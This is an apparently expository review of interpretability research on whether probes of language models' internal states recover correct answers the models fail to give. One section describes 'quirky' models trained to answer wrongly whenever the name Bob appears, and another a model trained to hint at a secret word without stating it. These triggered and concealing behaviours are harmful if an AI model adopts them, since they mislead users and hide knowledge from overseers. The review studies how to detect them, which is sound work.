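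Those probes were trained and tested on the same kind of question. Orgad and colleagues also trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most combinations did better than chance, but they did little better than output probabilities did on the same questions, so the results are weak evidence that the models have one general internal marker of truth. The probes transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another or between tests of common sense.

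An operator who wants this advantage therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of question and a way to identify which kind each new question is. A general assistant receives many requests that fit none of the training sets, and for those the output probabilities are probably about as good as readings from intermediate layers.

### The model that always says YES

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the gap between what models know and what they answer can be closed only with internal access. Their main case was Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions, even though its final YES/NO margin had an AUC of 0.887 and a probe reached 0.964.

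They traced the failure to a threshold offset, which measures how far the typical margin lies from zero, the cut-off between YES and NO:

offset = average margin / standard deviation of the margins

In Qwen3-0.6B it was 4.6, and even the lowest margins were above zero.

The correction is a single number, τ, and the system says YES only if the margin is greater than τ. The questions came from 30 patterns of argument, each filled in with 20 different topics. For each pattern, Villuri and colleagues set τ on the other 29 and tested it on that one. τ was about 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent.

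Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, which someone running a real service would seldom know. The correction is also specific to the prompt. When the researchers applied it to a differently worded question, accuracy was 77 to 83 percent if the two wordings had similar offsets, but 63 to 75 percent if the offsets were two standard deviations apart.

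Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01 and accuracy rose to about 82 percent, while the margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The examples seem to have taught this model little about logic and mostly shifted its margins so that zero became a sensible cut-off. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2 percent. The probe, which read the model's states without any written reasoning, was 89.8 percent accurate.

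Villuri and colleagues found the same pattern across five models from three families when they varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options. In 90 combinations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Meaningless labels caused a different failure. When "B" stood for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's margin dropped as low as 0.03. Changing the cut-off cannot fix this because the ranking itself was almost perfectly backwards.

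With the original YES and NO labels, larger models had much less to repair.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, corrected cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the final margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The 8B model was less accurate in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, not because of hidden knowledge.

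The probe's high AUC also overstates how much logic it detected. When the researchers showed the model only the conclusion, without the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because a negated sentence often looks implausible by itself. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped, where the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

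### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers carry no information, comparing the margin with a probe can show why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the final margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off or worked examples |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to internal states |
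| Absent | low | low | neither |

On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B's problem was mostly miscalibration, with a small amount of concealment. To test whether the method could also show when there was nothing to find, the researchers built a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. False claims used the true end points of other paths, so the claim alone did not reveal the answer. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to find. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which was the closest result to concealment in these tests.

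"Absent" is slightly too strong for the last diagnosis. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible one would detect, and longer reasoning may let the model work out an answer it had not yet computed.

Miscalibration does not explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because K depends only on the order of the scores. A model whose P(True) was too high by the same large amount for every candidate would have the same K as a well-calibrated one. Their gap, especially the 57 percent in Gemma, is therefore closer to the concealed kind. The two studies are compatible if small models' knowledge fails to reach their yes/no verdicts mainly because of a bad cut-off, but fails to reach their answers about obscure facts for some other reason. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and position tracking, not recall of facts, so their conclusion that most hidden knowledge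 is already in the output probabilities may not apply to recall.

They also give a reason to doubt some of the earlier evidence. When they asked models to write out a conclusion instead of judging one, probes again seemed to predict whether it was correct. But ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted this as well or better. With careful labels for correctness, those features had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, against 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to see in the text. Crude labels based on matching keywords made the problem worse because they partly measured an answer's form, which inflated the scores of probes that had detected form. Probes on written answers therefore need to be compared with predictions from the text itself as well as with output probabilities.

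### Large gains over a simple baseline

Some very large gains over output probabilities come from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, who tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 questions with known answers and fed the model each question followed by a candidate answer. From the internal state for the correct answer they subtracted the average state for the wrong ones, then averaged these differences over the 50 questions:

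direction = average of [h(correct answer) − average h(wrong answers)]

A new candidate's score is the dot product of its internal state and this direction, which measures how strongly the state points in that direction. The best layer was usually about two thirds of the way through the network.

The baseline chose the candidate answer whose text the model gave the highest probability after the question, adjusted for length. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option science questions, choosing by the direction instead raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 48 to 80 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 28.7 to 80.4 percent. A probe trained on the same examples did about as well, so the simpler method lost little accuracy.

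The method did not carry over well to other kinds of task. In most of the models, the directions fitted on ARC-Challenge, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly unrelated. The ARC-Challenge direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. When the model wrote its own answers to trivia questions and the direction was used to choose among five of them, accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's ordinary answers.

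The baseline was also fairly weak. It scores each candidate without showing the model the other options, and a correct answer in unusual wording can get a low probability. On TruthfulQA it was right only 29 to 40 percent of the time, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as near or below chance. In the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, P(True) ranked answers better than this kind of score in every case, and it doesn't need internal access either.

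So the direction contains information about correctness, but we can't tell from the size of the gains how much of it someone who reads only the output couldn't get, because a better way of asking the model might recover some of it.

### What each level of access recovers

By asking again in another form, someone who sees only the text can recover more than the first reply suggests. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model correctly answered four separate questions about it. Two of the four were reversed, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

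The frontier models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first. The definitions make some gap likely, since a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one easy task, but as known only if it succeeds on four harder ones. Even so, reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparent hidden knowledge may consist of such facts, and that the right prompt could bring them out.

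Output probabilities reveal a good deal more than the answer alone, and how much more depends on how many of them the operator can see. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues showed pictures of simple objects to three models that handle images and text, and asked yes/no questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. They trained probes to recover other details of the picture from the model's final scores or internal states. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column gives the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better.

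| What the probe could read | Size of the object asked about | Error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 50% | 2.00 |
| Final scores for "yes" and "no" | 56% | 1.78 |
| The 20 highest final scores for each question | 66% | 1.58 |
| Final scores for two tokens per layer of the model | 81% | 1.27 |
| Best internal state | 89% | 0.60 |

Twenty scores is a realistic limit, because several commercial services provide that many. The final scores kept details of the object in question fairly well but lost most details of the background. If this holds for text, information about whether an answer is right should survive better than most, since it bears directly on the model's next output. The experiment didn't test that, and its probes used thousands of labelled examples.

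Two studies measured how much internal states help detect wrong answers beyond what the output or the prompt reveals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to a detector that already used output information. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, partly because the output-based detector was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured the improvement over what the prompt alone reveals, such as how hard that category of question usually is. Internal states improved the prediction of correct answers by 2.4 percentage points overall but made it 2.5 points worse for obscure questions. Both differences were within the noise.

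That paper also gives a reason to expect small gains. A model's internal states must contain its choice of whether to refuse, but whether its answer is correct also depends on the world, so it can be wrong without any internal sign of the error.

Numerical estimates seem to be the strongest case for reading answers from internal states. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model fitted to internal states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length. But a written number leaves out the other values to which the model gave high probability, and averaging many sampled estimates might recover some of the same information.

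Most of the internal measurements come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on questions with short answers and clear labels. Villuri and colleagues used artificial English problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their probe's advantage shrank as model size increased, but three sizes from one family are weak evidence about models many times larger. Gekhman and colleagues found a gap in Qwen3-32B almost as large as the one in Llama 3 8B, so size alone may not remove it. For frontier models, the evidence from Calderon and colleagues comes only from text. They found that these models fail to recall many facts they have encoded and that reasoning recovers about half of these, but they did not test whether a probe could find the rest.

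## Does a probe read the model's answer or work out its own?

A probe can pick out a right answer that the model did not give, even if the model never computed that answer. The probe is itself a trained classifier, and the internal state it reads contains information about the question as well as anything the model has computed from the question. The probe may have found the answer in the state, or it may have worked the answer out from other information there.

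A probe that reads an answer the model has computed benefits from the model's abilities, even on questions harder than any in the probe's training set. Otherwise, the probe is a second, far smaller model working out its own answer, and an operator has little reason to trust it over the original model on difficult questions.

### Decodable, used or believed

Researchers make three kinds of claim about an answer in an internal state, and each needs different evidence:

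- The answer is decodable if a classifier can recover it from the state.
- The model uses the answer if changing that information changes what the model goes on to do.
- The model in some sense believes the answer if the information also stays the same when the prompt pushes for a different one, and guides the model across many kinds of question.

An accurate probe is evidence only that the answer can be decoded. It may be detecting something that merely correlates with its label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which may recognise individual words and so get the category right.

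Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe decodes. If a probe can recover a speaker's identity from a speech model's states, that is a privacy problem either way. A probe can also be enough for an operator who only wants a warning about wrong answers, provided the warning stays reliable on new questions.

Showing use takes an intervention. In a 2021 study that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes, Elazar and colleagues found the direction in the states that a linear probe relied on, removed it, and measured how the model's performance changed. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal is:

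h′ = h − (h · w) w

Every state then has a value of zero along w, so the probe has nothing left to read. If the model behaves as before, it did not depend on that direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes Elazar and colleagues' finding that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters to the task.

Some papers define "used" more weakly than this. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) counts information as used if it can be decoded by the model's own last step, the unembedding, as in the logit lens. That doesn't show whether the output depends on the information.

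### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from states that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They used ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed in every sentence. If "dog" drew the label for adverbs, it counted as an adverb everywhere. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

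selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real task, where the large network scores 97.3 percent. But the large network does almost as well on meaningless labels, so its score reveals little about ELMo.

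Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. Someone who picks an intermediate layer by probe accuracy alone could choose one because it helps the probe memorise.

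*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so a probe does best there by just memorising each word's label.

Newer studies design the control to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

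Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but they are less useful for detecting one that calculates its own answer from information in the model's state, which is the main worry with arithmetic.

### The true sum behind a wrong one

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions such as 652 + 185, always with a sum below 1,000. The model got about 1 percent wrong, and nearly all its wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit. The researchers collected 800 additions, about half of which the model had got wrong, and read the model's state at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. They trained some probes to predict the hundreds digit the model was about to write and others to predict the hundreds digit of the true sum. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90 percent of the time.

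The probes for the true sum cannot have just read the model's upcoming output, because then they would have been right only about half the time. To reach 90 percent accuracy overall, a probe must have been right on at least about 80 percent of the sums the model got wrong.

However, the question also determines the true sum. Its hundreds digit is just the two numbers' hundreds digits added together, plus one if the tens carry over. A probe that could read both numbers from the state might work out that digit itself.

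To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 of 26 to read the two numbers. Depending on the digit, these probes were right 88 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers argued that if the probes for the true sum were doing the addition, they should also succeed at layer 5, where the numbers are already available. But those probes became accurate only at much deeper layers. The researchers concluded that the later states probably contain partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines and the model's last step may not fully decode.

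The test makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole addition, but it doesn't show how much of it they did. Reading one digit is easier than reading several, adding them and tracking a carry, which the probes would have had to learn from only 560 training examples. By layer 25, the model may have rearranged the numbers, or partial results such as the sum of each column, into a form that lets a small classifier finish the addition. Probe accuracy would then rise with depth even if the model never assembled the right answer.

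As a control, researchers could train the same probes to predict the hundreds digit of the difference between the two numbers, which a model doing addition does not need to compute. If the probes succeeded in the late layers, they would be doing the arithmetic themselves. Intervening on the states would test whether the model uses the information, but the study did not do this.

The probes were still useful for catching errors. Sun and colleagues detected wrong sums with over 90 percent accuracy by combining the two predictions or by training a probe on correctness. They compared this with a 50 percent baseline, so it's unclear how well the model's output probabilities would have done. The detectors were about 85 percent accurate, without retraining, on additions inside word problems where the model wrote each step as an equation. When the model reasoned in ordinary prose, the best detector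 was 72 percent accurate.

The model usually did not correct an error after a detector flagged it. In the word problems, a detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it recompute, it corrected 11.8 percent of the wrong steps and kept all the right ones. In normal use, where only about 6 percent of such steps are wrong, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

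### Does it have to be the model's own state?

If a probe reads something that a particular model has worked out, it should do better with that model's states than with another's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained probes to predict, from the state at the end of a question, whether a model would answer correctly. One probe read that model's own states. The others read the states that the same question produced in the other models, or in a model built to represent text.

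On ordinary test sets, a model's own states did not reliably predict its success better than another model's states did. Gemma's own states did slightly better on factual questions, but they also predicted the other models' success well, which suggests that Gemma has better general representations, not special access to itself. For the other two models, another model's states worked about as well as their own. A probe can therefore predict Llama's errors without any information from inside Llama, presumably by detecting how hard the question is.

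Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this null result was misleading. The two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe that detected whether Gemma would succeed could also appear to predict Llama's success well. The researchers therefore tested the same probes again, using only questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

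The table shows the AUC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The results come from a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
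| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own states gave the probe a small but statistically significant advantage. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the probe detects whether the model is retrieving a particular fact. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any depth.

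The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5 percent, meaning that the model's own probe closed about 5 percent of the distance to a perfect score. The absolute difference is tiny. The TriviaQA figures for Gemma imply an AUC of about 0.53 for its own probe and 0.50 for the best outside probe, so both were close to guessing. The comparison also puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because on these questions anything they detect about their own model's success favors the wrong prediction. The result is evidence that the states contain some information specific to the model, but most of what these probes usually detect is available elsewhere.

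These probes read the model's internal state before it had written anything, and they predicted whether it would succeed, not what it would answer. Probes that read the state at the words of an answer, like those of Orgad and colleagues, may detect more information specific to the model.

### Recalling a fact or getting it right

A probe may also detect whether the model is drawing on something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is right. For example, a model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may answer that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such an error comes from the same internal process as a correct answer.

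Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete about 12,300 factual statements, and sorted the errors by cause. For each error, they blocked the model's attention from the end of the prompt to the name of the subject and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than was typical for correct answers, the error depended on an association with the subject (an "associated" error). Otherwise it was more like a guess (an "unassociated" error). Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

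The researchers then trained classifiers to separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives AUC.

| What the classifier read | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
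| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

A probe reached 0.93 on guesses, but the same method did only moderately well on errors caused by a strong association, so the high score alone doesn't show that the probe detects truth. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned. Part of the similarity between association errors and correct answers follows from how they defined the groups, but they also found it in other measurements, such as the size of the internal states.

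Still, 0.69 is well above the 0.49 for output probabilities, so the states contained some information about truth that was not reflected in the model's confidence. An auditor could use this information as weak evidence, but would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

Associated errors are also more common on subjects that users are likely to ask about. They made up 1 percent of all answers about the least-known subjects and 14 percent of those about the best-known. If an operator tests a probe mostly on obscure facts, it could therefore look better than it would be in use.

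A probe's accuracy also depends on how plausible the false statements are. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used statements such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", in which the false part was chosen at random. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues repeated that work in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) and got nearly the same results. Probes on the middle layer of Llama 2 7B averaged 83 percent accuracy on topics they had not trained on. On new false statements that were plausible to the model, they averaged 74 to 77 percent, depending on the training data.

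Finally, Servedio and colleagues had the models write the statements. They asked Llama 2 7B and Meta's older OPT-6.7B each trivia question ten times and kept the questions the model answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained on answers to other quizzes classified these answers as right or wrong with only 55 to 59 percent accuracy on average, depending on the model and layer, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

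That test is deliberately hard, because it leaves out every question that the model consistently gets right or wrong. The probes also read the last token of each answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their clearest signal from the words that contain the answer, so a better probe might have been more accurate. But an operator most needs help choosing between two answers in these cases, and the probes gave very little help, even though the method had looked accurate on artificial statements.

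### Wrong answers for Bob

The best evidence that a probe can track the truth independently of the output comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023). They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, for example, the model learned to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. They used eight base models and twelve datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

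They then trained linear probes only on prompts with Alice, where the right answer and the model's output were the same. A probe could succeed on these by learning to detect either one. The prompts with Bob, where the two differed, showed which it had learned.

In middle layers, the probes usually continued to give the right answer. Mallen and colleagues measured this as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovered:

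gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) / (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of one trained on the right answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. It recovered 75 percent when it was trained only on easy questions for Alice and tested on hard ones for Bob. In that test its AUC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

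In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's wrong output instead. The researchers therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on trusted questions as it does at its best layer. The finding is one of the stronger arguments for reading an intermediate layer, because the last layer can be where a readout is most likely to repeat the error.

However, these models still had to give the right answer for Alice, and the training for Bob mostly changed which answer they gave, so the right answer was likely to remain available inside them. A model that had learned the same mistake in every context might have no correct answer left for a probe to find. The probes could also, in principle, have worked out some answers themselves, since the question is the same whoever asks it. That is less likely here than with the arithmetic probes, because all of Mallen's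 probes were linear and they carried over to harder questions.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The logit lens and other internal methods helped recover it, but so did methods that used only the model's text.

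### Looking for truth without labels

All the probes so far needed someone to supply correct answers. This is a problem when nobody can check the model's work, and labelers can also pass on their own mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth using only its logical structure, such as the fact that the answer to a question can't be both yes and no.

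Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), gives the model each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". After adjusting for the obvious difference between the two words, a probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training makes the following loss as small as possible across many questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

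The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option. Probes trained on correct labels averaged 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

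But many things besides truth have this structure. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could assign p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 to every question containing the word "film", and the reverse to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe has nothing to do with truth.

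The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that the probe could extract the property from real states, so the researchers ran experiments. They ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. In the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS often learned to detect which word was there, and its accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In another test, the prompt described a character as an expert whom everyone copies and included her randomly chosen opinion of the review. CCS and two other methods that use no labels predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

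The states still contained information about the review, but it was no longer the most prominent pattern. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would think. This also makes it hard to show that a model believes something, because a language model can represent the views of a user, an expert and a fictional speaker at once, and a consistent set of answers could belong to any of them.

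Results for these methods on the quirky models were mixed. CCS probes that worked on Alice's easy questions rarely switched to following the model's wrong output for Bob. But CCS recovered only 54 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 75 percent for the best probe trained with labels. When the researchers trained CCS on all the prompts without labels, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15 percent.

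### Tests for a readout

A readout should outperform baselines that do not use the model's internal states before an operator treats it as the model's answer. One baseline is the model's final margin or output probabilities, which recovered much of the apparent hidden knowledge in the earlier comparisons. Another is a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. A probe on another model's states is a stricter baseline because it also captures how difficult or familiar the question is. For arithmetic and other calculations, the operator can also test whether the probe produces a result that the model did not need to compute.

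The readout should also work on types of task that were not in its training data. Testing on a random split of one dataset is not enough, because probes often learn signs of correctness that apply to only one skill. The test set should include harder questions than the training set, text that the model wrote itself, and prompts that push the model towards a wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues also recommend reporting results separately for guesses and for errors caused by strong associations, because a probe can score well on average and still fail on the second group.

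Finally, changing the information that the probe reads should change the model's answers in the expected way. Removing a random direction of the same size is a useful control, since any disturbance can make a model less accurate. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that interventions raise their own questions about whether they are effective, faithful and selective. A direction may carry several kinds of information, and a model may hold a second copy of the information the researcher removed.

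If the readout gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one, the model was not following the readout on that question, so removing the information behind the readout may change nothing. The researcher has to remove it on questions the model answers correctly and see whether accuracy falls, or strengthen it on questions the model gets wrong and see whether the right answer appears.

Two equally accurate probes can give different results on this test. In the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues compared logistic regression probes with a simpler kind that subtracts the average state for false examples from the average for true ones. The two kinds of probe recovered 68 and 69 percent of the gap on Bob's hard questions, but intervening along the simpler probes' directions changed the models' outputs far more. An operator therefore has to run the intervention on the same probe it plans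 to deploy.

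## Does replacing the final answer with an earlier one make a system more accurate?

Replacing the final output with a readout makes a system more accurate only if it repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones:

net gain = wrong answers repaired − right answers broken

A good model gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so replacing its final answers with earlier ones has many more chances to introduce errors than to fix them. The replacement can correct most of the model's errors and still lower accuracy if it also makes a small share of the right answers wrong.

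Replacing Qwen3-4B's final answers with a probe's would have raised accuracy from 93.2 to 95.0 percent on the 1,200 logic questions used by Villuri and colleagues. The model made 82 errors. The probe, which was trained on other patterns of argument, gave the right verdict on 63.4 percent of these, or about 52. It gave 1,140 right answers overall, so it must have been wrong on about 30 questions that the model got right.

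| | Probe right | Probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 1,088 | 30 | 1,118 |
| Model wrong | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| Total | 1,140 | 60 | 1,200 |

Replacing every answer with the probe's would therefore gain about 22 correct answers, or 1.8 percentage points. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO did not achieve this improvement for this model. But the gain is much smaller than one might expect from the 63.4 percent. It is also less certain than it would be with 1,200 independent questions, because these came from only 30 patterns of argument.

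The gain would have disappeared if the probe had broken 4.7 percent of the model's right answers, and it broke 2.7 percent. This margin shrinks as the model improves. At the same rates, with a model that was 97 percent accurate, the probe would have repaired 23 answers and broken 31. The probe therefore has to improve along with the model for the replacement to keep raising accuracy.

An operator can reduce the damage by replacing an answer only when the probe's confidence is above a high cut-off. The operator would then need to repeat the calculation for the remaining disagreements, using questions with known answers that were not used to train the probe or choose the cut-off.

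### Some layer had the right answer

Some of the most striking figures in favour of early answers include only the errors that an earlier answer could fix, not the new errors it could introduce. In *RAEE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer language model from 2019, on classification tasks such as judging film reviews. They report that when the final prediction was wrong, an intermediate layer had the right one 90.66 percent of the time on average. They conclude that taking the answer from the right layer could correct these errors.

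But they identified the proper layer by looking at the correct answer, which a deployed system doesn't have. With enough layers to choose from, even random guesses would look impressive. If ten layers each answered a yes/no question by flipping a coin, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − (1/2)^10 = 0.999

Layers are not independent, and neighbouring ones mostly agree, but only a few independent guesses are needed to reach 90.66 percent on a two-way question. At least one of three coin flips would be right 87.5 percent of the time, and at least one of four would be right 93.8 percent of the time.

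If a question has two possible answers and the final answer is wrong, any layer that disagrees with it is right. The 90.66 percent figure then mostly measures how often the layers disagree. They may disagree just as often when the final answer is right, and any layer that disagrees with it is then wrong.

A useful test has to pick the layer without seeing the correct answer, as RAEE does. Its designers first ran the model on labelled examples and recorded which layers gave the right label for each. For a new input, the system finds the 12 most similar examples. A layer gains support from each example it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.9, and closer examples count for more. The system stops at the layer with the most support.

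The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the grammar task, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Task | Full RoBERTa-Large | RAEE |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels (SST-2) | 83.60 | 84.63 |
| Film reviews, two labels (MR) | 80.80 | 81.55 |
| Film reviews, five labels (SST-5) | 34.98 | 33.57 |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 79.55 | 68.05 |
| Positive or negative phrases (MPQA) | 67.60 | 78.55 |
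| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 51.45 | 84.05 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 32.40 | 62.40 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2.03 | 14.48 |
| **Average** | 54.05 | 63.41 |

On SST-2, correcting 90.66 percent of the errors would have raised accuracy to about 98 percent, but the actual rule raised it by one point. On customer reviews, where the full model was also fairly good, the rule lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. More than four fifths of the average gain came from two tasks, SUBJ and TREC, where the full model did badly and, on SUBJ, was close to guessing.

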